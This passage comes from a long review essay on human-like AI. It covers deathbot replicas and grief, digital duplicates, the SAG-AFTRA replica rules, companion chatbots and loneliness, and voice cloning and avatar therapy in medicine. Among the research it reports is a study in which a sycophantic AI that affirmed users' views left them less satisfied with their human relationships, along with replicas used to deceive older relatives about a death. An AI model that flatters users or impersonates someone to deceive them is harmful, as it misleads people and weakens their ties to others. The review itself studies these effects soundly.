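- restrict replicas to adults;
- explain the risks and make it plain that the user is talking to an AI;
- obtain consent from the people who will use the replica, and encourage it from those who will be copied;
- keep replicas on dedicated platforms that send no outside notifications;
- offer a respectful way to retire a replica.

They reject an outright ban on replicas made without the dead person's consent, because providers would struggle to verify it. Instead, the software could ask whoever uploads the data whether the dead person ever discussed how they wanted to be remembered. This is a weak protection, since a determined relative can click past the question. In 2025 Hollanek told a Polish news agency that the industry was still largely unregulated (Polskie Radio, 2025).

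Only the requirement to be open about the AI has much to do with how lifelike a replica is. This seems right for the harms in the stories, because the grandmother's advertisement would still be offensive in a robotic voice, and the father's messages would be just as unwelcome even in the third person.

Replicas can also be used to deceive. Morris and Brubaker report that a Chinese company, Super Brain, makes replicas that can phone or video-call relatives, and that some customers use them to avoid telling an older relative about a death. This only works if the likeness is good, so a plainly artificial voice would prevent it. Chinese regulators have proposed draft rules that would also prevent it, by banning the imitation of elderly users' relatives.

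### Whether a replica obstructs grief

According to older theories of grief, mourners recover by detaching themselves from the dead. Since the 1990s, many researchers have accepted that a continuing bond can be healthy, whether people maintain it by keeping possessions, visiting a grave or imagining what the person would have said. The philosophers Joel Krueger and Lucy Osler argue that replicas may help sustain such a bond, as summarised in *The digital afterlife* (Moriuchi, Hollebeek and colleagues, 2026).

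Nora Lindemann is more worried. In *The Ethics of ‘Deathbots’* (2022), she describes grief as a changing process in which a mourner feels torn between acknowledging the loss and denying it. A replica can disrupt this process and harm the mourner's well-being, because it shapes their emotions while they grieve. But Lindemann also thinks replicas may help people with severe or prolonged grief, and she suggests regulating them as medical devices. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska find this too restrictive. They also find it too narrow, because it would cover only replicas designed to help with grief, and the ones in their stories about the grandmother and the father had other purposes.

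Much of the dispute depends on whether talking to a replica resembles talking at a graveside. One Character.AI user quoted in *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) thought it was "not really very different", since mourners have always imagined what the dead would reply. Morris and Brubaker accept that such one-sided conversations are common and generally healthy, but point out that the dead do not usually answer. A widow who imagines her husband's answer composes it from her own memories, and she can stop or revise it. A company's software composes a replica's reply, which may surprise her. That is part of the appeal, but the reply may also be something he would never have said.

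The timing of a replica's messages may matter as much as its realism. Morris and Brubaker draw on the psychologists Margaret Stroebe and Henk Schut, who hold that mourners need to move between dwelling on the loss and building a new life, and need some control over when they do each. A replica that sends notifications takes away some of that control, no matter how it speaks, while one that waits for the mourner to start a conversation does not. On this account, Lindemann and her critics could both be right, but about different products.

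### What bereaved users report

Evidence from people who have used replicas is sparse and consists mostly of interviews. *The "Conversation" about Loss* (Xygkou, Siriaraya and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with ten mourners, nine of them men, who had used chatbots such as Replika and Project December. Five had talked to a simulation of the person they had lost, according to the science magazine Undark. Most of the ten had used their chatbots for less than a year, and Xygkou described this use as a "transitional stage". This is mildly reassuring, because people seemed to stop by themselves. But ten volunteers from online forums are too few to show how often someone doesn't stop, especially since only about one bereaved person in ten develops prolonged grief disorder.

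*Designing Conversations with the Dead* (Manning, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an experiment. In it, 16 bereaved people tried a first-person replica and a third-person replica, in random order, for about 20 minutes each. The replicas were crude. A researcher gave GPT-4 the participant's description of the dead person's character and way of speaking, then copied messages back and forth by hand, so each reply took 60 to 90 seconds. The replicas had no voice or picture, and the model had none of the dead person's own messages.

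Even so, some participants were deeply moved. One said she was getting the closure she had badly needed, and another thanked the replica for keeping her grandmother's promise to visit her after death. Participants generally found the first-person version more immediate and believable, but some preferred the distance of the third-person version. One woman said the third-person version "felt less like impersonating" and found the other "almost too real". Several participants feared that they or their relatives could come to rely on a first-person replica.

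The third-person design did not reliably keep that distance. Several people addressed it as "grandma" or "grandpa" as soon as it introduced itself as speaking about their grandparent, while nobody made the opposite mistake. Restricting how a replica speaks therefore doesn't restrict how people speak to it, though the third-person design does keep the replica from writing "I miss you."

Manning and colleagues do not report how many participants preferred each version. They also describe one woman's dead relative as her grandmother, mother and sister in different places, so the paper's individual stories should be read with some caution. A single session also can't show whether anyone would become dependent.

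In *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had used a replica for one month to two years. Seventeen had used Doubao, a general-purpose assistant. Rules that applied only to companies selling replicas of the dead would not cover people like them, because anyone can describe a dead relative to an ordinary chatbot and ask it to play the part.

Most of these users said that the replica gave them emotional relief. One woman felt guilty because she had once thought that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. When she talked to the replica, she felt that her grandmother was forgiving her, though she knew it was not real. Another woman had told a friend about her grief, and the friend said she had to move forward. The replica gave her support that her friend had not. Participants became uneasy when they sensed that a replica might begin to replace contact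 with the living. They were recruited online and had kept using replicas, so it is not surprising that most of them liked the experience.

Larger studies have mostly asked people about products they have not tried. Moriuchi and colleagues surveyed 197 bereaved people, and then another 200 who had first watched videos about replicas. Most of the interest came from people bereaved within the past seven or eight years. In the second survey, people who viewed replicas favourably intended to use one mainly if they also considered the technology ethical. Such intentions are a poor guide to how someone will feel after six months of talking to a replica of a dead parent.

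None of these studies varied how realistic a replica was while keeping everything else the same. The evidence on realism is indirect and comes from what happened when replicas made mistakes.

### Whether a poor likeness protects the mourner

Mistakes do sometimes put people off a replica. Li and Lan found that an illogical answer or a false memory could remind people that they were talking to software and lead them to step back. In Manning and colleagues' study, a man lost interest after one greeting that his stepfather would never have used. The journalist Lottie Hayton, who tried replicas of both her dead parents, recognised her father's voice and her mother's smile but was distressed by how unlike her parents the replicas otherwise were. She gave them up and concentrated on her friends, which is the result advocates of caps want, but she got there through a painful experience.

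Other users correct a replica's flaws or explain them away. One of Li and Lan's interviewees told the replica of her father, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." Another decided that his uncle's replica forgot things because his uncle had been old. A user who has spent months improving a replica may find it harder to give up, so making a replica deliberately poor could increase the user's involvement.

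The mistakes that harm memory most are probably the ones nobody notices. When one woman showed her grandmother's replica an old photograph, it replied that the day had been windy and that the woman had wrapped her own scarf around her grandmother's neck. She could not tell whether she had forgotten this or the software had made it up. A robotic voice would not have helped, because the questionable detail was in the words. Some Character.AI users also feared that a chatbot's version of a person would replace their real memories.

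Mourners also change the likeness on purpose. Li and Lan's interviewees left out family secrets and unpleasant traits, and one was gradually forgetting how stubborn and stern her father had been. Morris and Brubaker worry instead that an accurate replica could keep reminding people of faults they would naturally have forgotten. A more accurate replica is not always kinder, but a flattering one may leave the mourner attached to an inaccurate version of the person.

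Participants in Manning and colleagues' study cared more about whether a reply had the right tone than whether it was factually correct. A convincing manner with unreliable facts is therefore the riskiest combination for memory, since users are unlikely to check what feels right. A better cap would make the presentation plainly artificial while keeping the content accurate. Fredbot comes close, because every sentence it produces is one that Fred Kurzweil wrote. A third-person replica could do something similar by giving the source and date of each claim and stating when it has none.

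A drawback is that neither design could have given the woman with the guilty conscience the feeling that her grandmother forgave her. Allowing first-person replicas for a fixed period might preserve some of that benefit, if they don't invent memories of shared events, but nobody has tested such a design on mourners.

### Whether duplicates make a living person less valuable

People can also make replicas of someone who is still alive. *Non-death loss and GenAI* discusses replicas made to cope with losses other than death. For example, a man might copy a former partner who has stopped speaking to him. The former partner can object to being copied. The two might also have reconciled one day, and the replica could take the place of that reconciliation.

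In 2024 the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm asked whether such duplicates could make people less valuable even when everyone consents. People often value things partly because they are scarce, and there is normally only one of each person. If a duplicate can do some of what a person does, that person becomes less scarce and seemingly less valuable. But duplicates may also increase the good a person can do. A tutor who teaches 20 hours a week could have a replica that teaches 2,000. Far more pupils would benefit, but the price of an hour with the real tutor might fall.

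Voinea, Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Duplicates, Relational Scarcity, and Value*, imagine a chatbot of oneself that could fool close friends and family in text, downloaded to millions of computers. They introduce the idea of "relational scarcity" to examine how this would affect the value of relationships. The idea is useful because a friend's attention is limited in a way that a replica's is not. A friend who spends an evening with one person gives up the chance to spend it with someone else, which is part of what makes the visit a gift, and a million copies would not give the friend more evenings to spend. Benjamin Lange extends the argument to groups, which have limited capacity to maintain their size, cohesion and function.

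Lundgren's reply, *There is No Scarcity Problem* (2024), concludes that Danaher and Nyholm's thesis has no support. There are good reasons to doubt the thesis, at least as a claim about a person's worth. Parents do not love a child less for having an identical twin, and hurting a stranger would be no less wrong if a perfect copy of them existed. Nyholm's response, *Digital Duplicates and Personal Scarcity* (2024), describes the original question as how duplicates "might be seen as" affecting people's value. That version is more modest and easier to accept, because people can come to treat someone as replaceable even if they are wrong to do so.

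The case for limiting how closely AI imitates a person is strongest for earnings, where the quality of the copy also matters most. Actors, for example, make a living by being hard to replace. A bad imitation of a famous voice hardly affects what the speaker can charge, but one that customers accept as equivalent may greatly reduce it.

### Why performers bargained for consent and pay

Morris and Brubaker note that fear of replicas was among the causes of the 2023 strike by SAG-AFTRA, the American screen actors' union. The contract that ended the strike set rules for consent and payment but did not limit how closely a replica could imitate an actor. Studios had to get an actor's consent, based on a reasonably specific description of the intended use. If a studio scanned an actor for a film and used the replica in that film, it generally had to pay for the days the actor would have worked in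 person. A studio that built a recognisable replica from existing footage had to get consent and negotiate a fee. Consent for a dead actor had to come from the estate or another authorised representative, with exceptions for uses such as satire and biography.

Limiting the quality of replicas would have made little sense here. Studios want replicas that audiences don't notice, for example to make an actor look younger or to put their face on a stunt double. Actors who have agreed to a replica want the same, because a clumsy copy makes them look bad. Unlike a limit on quality, paying actors for the days they would have worked removes much of a studio's financial incentive to use a replica. It also spares both sides from agreeing on a similarity threshold and revising it as the technology improves.

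Consent protects the person copied better than it protects anyone else. If a star agrees to let replicas appear in ten advertisements at once, nine other actors may lose a day's work. The daughter of the comedian George Carlin was distressed by an unauthorised AI comedy special in his voice, released in 2024. Even if an estate consents to a replica, a relative who disagrees could still be distressed. Consent may also fail to protect the person copied, since an extra who has to sign a scanning form on the morning of a shoot may not feel free to refuse.

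The contract was weaker on synthetic performers, which look like real people but not like anyone in particular. Studios that planned to use one in place of a human actor had to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain. They didn't need any individual's consent, and the contract set no fixed payment. In 2025 SAG-AFTRA condemned Tilly Norwood, a synthetic actress whose creators said talent agencies were interested in representing her. A limit on likeness to real individuals would not affect such a figure, but a rule that it must look artificial would, and might protect more jobs than requiring consent. That rule would also prohibit some visual effects that audiences enjoy and human artists are paid to make.

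An experiment with a celebrity character gives some idea of what a limit on quality would change. In *What Makes a Virtual Celebrity Agent Trustworthy in VR?*, Gao, Dai and colleagues (2026) made virtual versions of Sheldon Cooper from the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*. They varied his appearance (sculpted by hand, reconstructed by AI or not stylised) and gave him either a cloned voice or another synthetic one. Thirty people tried all six combinations in virtual reality.

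Appearance affected how much participants trusted the figure, how realistic and familiar it seemed, and how strongly they felt they were in someone's company. The choice of voice affected only realism and familiarity. The virtual versions still differed significantly from video of the real actor. With 30 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect of the voice on trust, and people may respond differently to a sitcom character than to an actor speaking as himself. If the result holds, a ban on cloned voices would make a celebrity's double less recognisable without making it much less persuasive. An advertiser could keep the face, hire a cheaper voice and still benefit from the trust, so the actor would need to control the use of both his face and his voice.

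## Whether attachment to an AI displaces people

An actor can count the days of work lost to a replica, but nobody keeps such a count for friends and partners, so it is harder to tell whether a companion chatbot has replaced anyone. The case for caps depends on the answer, because its second claim is that people who respond socially to an AI put it in a person's place, and its third is that this causes harm.

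### Three rival hypotheses

The displacement hypothesis is that a good part of the time people spend with a chatbot would otherwise be spent with other people. Suppose a man starts talking to a chatbot for 60 minutes a day, and as a result watches 40 minutes less television and sees his friends for 20 minutes less. A third of his time with the chatbot has replaced time with friends. A chatbot can also displace closeness without reducing time together, as when a woman still eats with her husband every evening but now tells only the chatbot what worries her.

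The compensation hypothesis is that people who already lack company turn to AI to make up for it, and that this takes little away from their human relationships because they have few. According to the stimulation hypothesis, practice with an AI makes people more confident with others, or more eager to see them, so human contact increases.

| Question | Displacement | Compensation | Stimulation |
|---|---|---|---|
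| Which comes first? | AI use, then less contact | Isolation, then AI use | AI use, then more contact |
| What happens if experimenters give people an AI companion? | Contact falls | Contact stays the same | Contact rises |
| What happens if they take it away? | Contact recovers | Contact stays low, and people may feel lonelier | Contact falls, unless the practice has lasting benefits |
| Who looks lonelier in a survey? | Users | Users | Non-users |

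Different people may fit different hypotheses. One person may also fit two in turn, for example by starting to use a chatbot after a divorce and then ignoring friends' invitations.

### Why surveys cannot separate them

In 2026 the polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 33% had used AI as a companion and that this group was lonelier than the rest. About 93% of the whole sample had at least one strong in-person friendship.

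Displacement and compensation both predict that AI users will be lonelier, so the survey can't distinguish between them. Users could be lonelier even if AI had no effect on anyone. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 young people, 200 are lonely, and 60% of the lonely ones use AI as a companion, compared with 25% of the others. That makes 320 users, close to the third that Gallup found. Lonely people make up 38% of the users but only 12% of the non-users. Gallup's researchers warn that they cannot tell whether the loneliness or the AI use came first.

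The two percentages imply that most young people who use AI as a companion have a strong in-person friendship. Of every hundred young people, 33 use AI this way and 7 lack such a friendship. Even if all 7 were among the 33, at least 26 of the 33, or nearly four in five, would have one. They could still be giving an AI some of the time or confidences they would otherwise give to friends.

Repeated surveys can at least show what changed first. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over twelve months. When people used chatbots more for company, they later reported more emotional isolation, as we would expect if chatbots displaced people. But the study measured emotional isolation with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt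 less connected later used chatbots more, while heavier use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. This looks more like people using chatbots to compensate for a lack of connection. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory. A bereavement or a move to a new city could also increase both loneliness and chatbot use without either causing the other.

In their year-long study of Character.AI users, Zhang and colleagues found that people who were more engaged with the chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person. An increase of one standard deviation in engagement was associated with a decrease of about 0.17 standard deviations in in-person time. People who spent less time with others also had lower well-being. The researchers consider this consistent with displacement, but they measured in-person time only at the second survey, so they could not check whether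 it had fallen. The same correlation would appear if people who already spent little time with others tended to engage more with the chatbots.

### Three weeks with Replika or word games

An experiment can avoid the problem by deciding at random who uses the AI. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants uploaded time-stamped screenshots as proof. The 155 who finished did their assigned task on an average of 6.6 days a week.

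Replika had no significant effect on loneliness or on social health, which participants rated with statements such as "I am happy with the friendships that I have." Its users did not rate their task as more helpful or more harmful to their relationships than the word-game players rated theirs. After one week and again after two, Replika users reported a stronger wish than the word-game players for someone to talk to, for support and for company (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale after the first week), but this difference had disappeared by the end of the study.

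Supporters of stimulation could read that result as a sign of desire for human contact. But because the questions asked what people wanted or needed "right now" and did not ask whether they then called a friend, the result could equally mean that the chatbot left them feeling short of company.

The absence of an overall effect is weaker evidence against displacement than it seems. With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, the trial could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.45 standard deviations or more. It also did not directly measure time spent with other people, so a participant who saw friends a little less often but remained happy with them would have looked unaffected.

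Guingrich and Graziano put more weight on anthropomorphism. People who began with a stronger wish for company attributed more human qualities to Replika, such as consciousness and the capacity to feel love (a rank correlation of 0.40), but lonelier people did not. Those who saw Replika as more human also said that it had affected their social lives more (0.52). The researchers conclude that chatbots affect human relationships through anthropomorphism, which they see as a possible cause for concern.

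However, these participants reported mostly good effects. Those who found Replika more human also thought it had helped their relationships more, and the correlation reached 0.71 by the last day. Their social health scores showed no corresponding change. Some people may give generous ratings to everything, since word-game players who attributed more of a mind to their games also tended to report larger social effects. The researchers also did not assign participants to more or less human-like versions of Replika. The trial therefore provides no evidence that making Replika less human-like would protect anyone's friendships.

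### A chatbot or a human stranger

If AI replaces time with other people, how much is lost depends on how well it does what they would have done. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a study in which Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues compared the two with 296 first-semester university students. Every day for two weeks, students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI called Sam, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry.

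Only the students who texted another person became less lonely. Talking to Sam, the chatbot, reduced loneliness no more than writing in a journal did, although it left students in a less negative mood. Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to return a person's kindness. Li suspects that people become less lonely partly by looking after someone else, which a chatbot gives them no real chance to do.

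*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, reports a more favourable result, that an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. Both findings can be true if a chat makes people feel better that evening without making them less lonely weeks later. The longer-term effect matters more for displacement. A student who swapped a daily exchange with a classmate for one with Sam would apparently lose something useful, even if each conversation with Sam was pleasant.

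First-year students have potential friends down the corridor, but Dunn, the senior researcher on the student experiment, cautions that a chatbot might still help more isolated people, such as some of the elderly.

The psychologist Nicholas Epley told Fortune (2026) that chatbots do not make people feel known the way a person does. A three-week trial suggests that some chatbots come close. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people either to a group without AI or to discuss personal matters every other day with an AI that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them. People with the affirming AI felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives, with a gap of 0.13 points on the researchers' scale, compared with 0.56 for people with the neutral AI.

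Those who used the affirming AI were also less satisfied with their real social lives than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), but they did not spend significantly less time with others. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single conversation with an affirming AI made participants more inclined to feel they had talked about their problem enough, and they expected that a friend or relative would need more effort to understand them. These differences were small, but they suggest how people could become less close to their friends before they start seeing them less, by saving difficult subjects for the AI.

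### Taking the AI away

The clearest experimental sign of displacement comes from people who mostly did not use AI for company. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. About 84% used it most often for productivity. The researchers paid half the participants to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the rest to do so for one day, and a browser extension blocked 36 AI services.

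The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. They also saw people in person more often, by 0.18 standard deviations. The increase in time spent socialising was not statistically significant over the whole period, but the gap between the groups widened over time. Working time did not change detectably. The difference in loneliness persisted two weeks after the experiment ended.

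Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. Only 7.7% of the written answers explicitly mentioned turning to people in this way, and 42.3% reported little or no change in their social lives. People who used AI for longer each day did not benefit more from stopping, but people who had held their accounts for longer did. A habit of asking the AI first may therefore matter more than the time spent using it.

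The result is tentative, partly because participants knew whether they were abstaining for one day or two weeks, and people who give something up for two weeks may expect to feel better. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, which stood to earn a much larger bonus. Zhao and colleagues tried to correct for the uneven dropout and got estimates of similar size. But the effect is so small that a few more lonely or contented people staying in one group could still matter.

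Taken at face value, the experiment suggests that a chatbot can displace people even when the user isn't attached to it. Someone can miss a conversation with their sister by asking a chatbot about roast lamb because it answers faster.

### Heavy and vulnerable users

Most of these effects are averages. If one user in twenty lost a full standard deviation of social contact and nobody else changed, the average would fall by 0.05 standard deviations, about a ninth of the smallest difference Guingrich and Graziano's trial could reliably detect. Kirk and colleagues' much larger trial found no measurable difference in social health between users of warmer and colder chatbots, but that comparison would not detect a loss common to both groups.

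Other evidence gives some reason to worry about such a minority. People with few human contacts who sought emotional support from AI companions reported lower well-being, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). In Fang and colleagues' trial of ChatGPT's voices, the heaviest users ended up socialising less. Researchers at Aalto University found more signs of loneliness and suicidal thoughts in Replika users' Reddit posts than in those of comparison groups. None of these findings establishes whether using AI contributed to these problems or people with these problems used AI more.

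Guingrich and Graziano used participants' loneliness, self-esteem, mental health and similar traits to sort the Replika group into 31 more vulnerable people and 47 less vulnerable ones. The more vulnerable people did not report larger effects on their social lives. This is mildly reassuring, but 31 volunteers chatting for ten minutes a day are a poor guide to someone who talks to a companion late into the night.

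Long studies can lose the people they most need to follow. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the most intensive Character.AI users were less likely to return for the second survey. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but a correction cannot show what happened to the users who did not return.

Interviews show that some people become less interested in human relationships after growing attached to an AI. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), one young woman said that talking to her AI companion had made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend, and another participant had become less concerned with finding a human partner. Yet nearly all the Replika users interviewed for *Digital Companionship* (2025) said they would still prefer human relationships when circumstances allowed, and some felt that the AI had helped them build confidence for those relationships. Interviews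 cannot establish how common either experience is.

### When replacement is a harm

Even clear evidence of displacement would not establish harm, because people often spend less time with one another when they move away, marry or take up a hobby. *The Code That Binds Us* (Manzini et al., 2024) offers a framework for judging whether a relationship with an AI assistant is appropriate, based on four values found in good human relationships: benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care. A relationship can be inappropriate because it directly harms the user, limits their personal development or exploits their emotional dependence. It can also be inappropriate because it leaves the user materially dependent on a company that has not adequately committed to meeting their needs.

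Under this framework, it matters what the AI replaced. If a user talks to a chatbot instead of arguing with an abusive partner, she may gain on all four values. If she talks to it instead of a therapist, she may lose treatment she needs, and *The Arc of Artificial Romance* cites earlier reports of people doing this. The loss of minor conversations is harder to judge. Asking a neighbour which drill to buy doesn't develop anyone's character, but Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that people who ask fewer such questions may be slightly lonelier.

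The strongest reason to worry about AI displacing friends and partners is its effect on personal development. Human relationships require compromise, and a companion that never needs anything lets its user avoid practising it. A shy teenager has more to lose from this than an older person who has already had long relationships.

Whether an AI displaces people also depends on whether anyone was available. A nurse who comes home at four in the morning and talks to a chatbot has probably not displaced anyone. But availability is a matter of degree. Namvarpour and colleagues observe that AI companions can replace offline conversations when they become easier to reach than other people, and a chatbot is almost always easier to reach. A fair test would be what the user would have done that evening without it. If the user would have reluctantly phoned a brother, the AI has replaced him, even if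 the user sincerely says that nobody was around.

How much human company is available to someone can also change. A person who knows nobody in a new city in October may have colleagues inviting her out by spring, and to be autonomous she must be able to leave the AI companion then.

Manzini and colleagues pay less attention to **the people left out**, as all four of their risks fall on the user. Zhang and colleagues note that when someone turns from a partner or friend to an AI, the other person also loses company and support. The boyfriend in the interview study did not choose the chatbot. If Li is right that people feel less lonely when they can care for someone, a friend whom nobody asks for help also loses a way to feel less lonely.

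This loss is real, but it does not always give the other person a claim. Adults may see less of a friend for any reason, and a regulator could hardly forbid a companion app from being more interesting than a boyfriend. The claim is much stronger when the person left out depends on the user, as a small child does on a father who spends bedtime talking to an AI. Zhang and colleagues also worry that many small withdrawals could weaken whole communities. They have no data on this, and the effect would be hard to detect in any study that recruits people separately instead of in groups of friends.

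### Whether likeness to a person makes the difference

A limit on how closely AI imitates a person is justified as a safeguard only if more human-like AI displaces more contact with people. The experiments that come closest to testing this have important gaps. Fang and colleagues asked about socialising, but both of the AI voices they tested sounded human. Kirk and colleagues varied the AI's warmth, but counted contact with people only as part of a broader score for social health.

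Shaphali Gupta, Sumit Saxena and Sonia Kataria varied realism more obviously. Petrova (2026) reports in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* that they assigned 350 university students to a chatbot with high or low emotional intelligence, presented as text or in augmented reality, which places digital images in the user's surroundings. The emotionally intelligent chatbot in augmented reality produced the strongest feelings of closeness and the steepest drop in students' desire for offline relationships.

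Advocates of caps would expect this pattern. But the students in the augmented-reality groups only watched a video and imagined the chatbot sitting beside them. They were predicting how they would feel about their friends, and the study was too short to show whether they would neglect them. Augmented reality is also more novel and absorbing than text, so the result may not be due to human likeness.

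Ibrahim and colleagues measured actual time with others and gave their three AIs identical instructions on tone and conversational style. The affirming version still made people less satisfied with their social lives, and people felt increasingly understood by it over the three weeks even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations. Limiting automatic agreement would address that effect more directly than giving the AI a flatter voice or a plainer face. The displacement in Zhao and colleagues' experiment seems to depend mostly on convenience, which a limit on human likeness would barely affect.

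## Who loses when fidelity is limited

Some people would lose a great deal under limits on human likeness. A man who is losing his speech wants a synthetic voice that sounds exactly like his own, and a general cap on how closely voice clones can match a real voice would forbid it. Other people may need the likeness less than they first appear to, so it is worth checking how much of each use's benefit depends on it.

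### Keeping a voice that illness takes away

Motor neurone disease destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles, including those used for speech. In voice banking, people record themselves while they can still talk, and software uses the recordings to build a synthetic voice. Later they type a message or select letters with their eyes, and a device reads it aloud in that voice. *Management of Dysarthria in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*, a clinical review of speech loss in the most common form of the disease, advises doctors to start providing communication aids when a patient's speech falls below 100 words a minute.

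Older systems joined fragments of the recordings, while newer ones use a neural network adapted to the speaker. *The tongue may not move, but the voice will* cites a comparison in which people rated the neural voices as more intelligible, more natural and closer to the original speaker.

Ian Barry, an Australian film and television director, tried two systems that make a synthetic copy of a person's voice, and describes them in an article with his speech pathologist (Barry and El-Wahsh, *Banking on My Voice*, 2025). His speech had been slurred for more than a decade when he first banked his voice in 2024. The software had him record 50 set phrases and faithfully copied his slow, blurred speech. He found each playback "a confronting reminder of how far my voice had fallen". A year later, ElevenLabs cloned his voice from a short recording made before he became ill. He could hear himself speak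 fluently again, and he rarely thinks of the voice as synthetic. He still has to type every sentence, which makes it hard to join a lively conversation, and the clone lacks some of the emotion of living speech.

This account comes from one man, who had old interviews from his career to clone his voice from and got ElevenLabs' service free. But the film critic Roger Ebert, who lost his speech to throat cancer, also cared about small details of likeness. A Scottish company rebuilt his voice from hours of broadcasts, and *Making my voice and owning its future* quotes him as pleased that "it knew exactly how I said 'I'".

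Many patients cannot bank a voice. *Implementing a Statistical Parametric Speech Synthesis System for a Patient with Laryngeal Cancer* describes a study of 61 people about to have their larynx removed. The researchers judged 31 of them unsuitable because their voices were already too poor or they could not cooperate well enough. Only 18 completed the recordings, which ranged from 210 to 1,400 sentences per person. Apple's Personal Voice needs about 15 minutes of reading, so more people could probably manage it now.

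The size of the benefit is uncertain because none of this evidence compares a patient's own cloned voice with a pleasant generic one over months of daily use. But a similarity cap would certainly remove the benefit. In the tongue-surgery study, researchers cloned patients' voices from brief clinic recordings. Three speaker-verification networks mostly scored the clones as similar to the patient's own recordings as those recordings were to one another. A threshold strict enough to block a good clone of a celebrity's voice would therefore block these clones too.

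Barry's clone also lets him take part in conversations with his family, whereas advocates of caps fear that clones will take people's place.

### Facing a hostile voice in therapy

Some people with psychosis hear voices that insult or threaten them, and medication does not always help. In avatar therapy, a patient designs a computer-generated face and voice to represent the most distressing one, then talks back to it.

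*Virtual Reality–Assisted Therapy Compared to Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (Beaudoin, Potvin and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in virtual reality. Patients choose the avatar's features, hair and skin colour, and adjust the pitch and volume of its voice to match what they hear. The therapist watches through a one-way mirror and speaks as the avatar through a device that alters the voice. At first the avatar repeats insults the patient has written down from their hallucinations. Over nine weekly sessions, it becomes less hostile and more supportive as the patient grows more assertive.

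The largest trial used an ordinary computer screen. In *Digital AVATAR therapy for distressing voices in psychosis*, Garety, Edwards and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 345 people in the UK to usual care alone, usual care plus a shorter course of avatar therapy, or usual care plus a longer course. Participants' distress averaged 15.8 on a 20-point scale at the start. After 16 weeks, the longer course had reduced distress by 1.60 points more than usual care, and the shorter course by 1.05. By 28 weeks, these differences had shrunk to 1.06 and 0.62 points and were no longer statistically significant, but people who took the longer course still heard their voices less often. In a separate analysis of 200 participants, *The Impact of AVATAR Therapy on Voice Hearing in Everyday Life*, people who took the longer course also reported less moment-to-moment distress at 28 weeks, although participants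 answered only about 40% of the questionnaires.

Avatar therapy has also compared well with other treatments. In *AVATAR therapy for auditory verbal hallucinations in people with psychosis*, Craig, Rus-Calafell and colleagues (2018) found that at 12 weeks it had reduced the severity of voices more than supportive counselling had. Beaudoin and colleagues compared it with a short course of cognitive behavioural therapy in 136 people whose schizophrenia had resisted medication. Three months after treatment, voices were 0.61 standard deviations less severe in the avatar therapy group, but the group did no better on the trial's other measures.

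*Audio Visual Assisted Therapy Aid for Refractory Auditory Hallucinations (AVATAR) therapy* (Opper, Henges and colleagues, 2026) pooled eight trials with 978 participants. The therapy reduced the severity of voices by 0.40 standard deviations at the end of treatment and by 0.25 about three months later. These effects are small but similar to those of the psychological treatment that guidelines already recommend, and many of these patients had found little relief elsewhere.

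It is much less clear that the avatar has to be a close match. Garety and colleagues' therapists spent about 20 minutes making it and aimed for a "good enough" likeness, treating 70% as a good match. In one of the eight pooled trials, patients faced a standardised avatar instead of designing their own, and that trial had one of the largest effects. However, only 14 people in it received the therapy, and they were compared with people on a waiting list, which tends to make a treatment look more effective. A rough likeness may well still be enough, so a cap that made the avatar look more like a cartoon would probably do the therapy little harm, whereas a rule against hostile personas would make it impossible.

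For now, a rule about AI might not affect avatar therapy, because a therapist usually supplies the avatar's words. Garety and colleagues say that work will soon begin on AI that could conduct the dialogues itself.

### Recordings of relatives in dementia care

Nursing homes sometimes use simulated presence therapy, in which they play recordings of relatives to residents with dementia who are distressed or agitated. A daughter might talk about a family holiday as if she were chatting with her mother.

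The evidence for simulated presence therapy is very weak. Cochrane's *Simulated presence therapy for dementia*, a 2020 review by an organisation that assesses medical evidence, found only three suitable trials, with 144 participants in all, mostly women over 80 with severe dementia. The trials differed too much for the reviewers to combine their results, and within each trial the apparent effect depended on how researchers measured behaviour. Two trials found no significant difference between a relative's recording and music chosen for the resident. None measured quality of life. The reviewers rated the evidence very low quality and drew no conclusion about whether the therapy works. *The use of technology by seniors with neurocognitive disorders in long-term care*, a later review, repeats this verdict.

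Two of the trials also played some residents a tape of another person's voice. This is the right comparison to test whether the voice has to belong to a relative, but the trials were too small and too prone to bias to settle the question.

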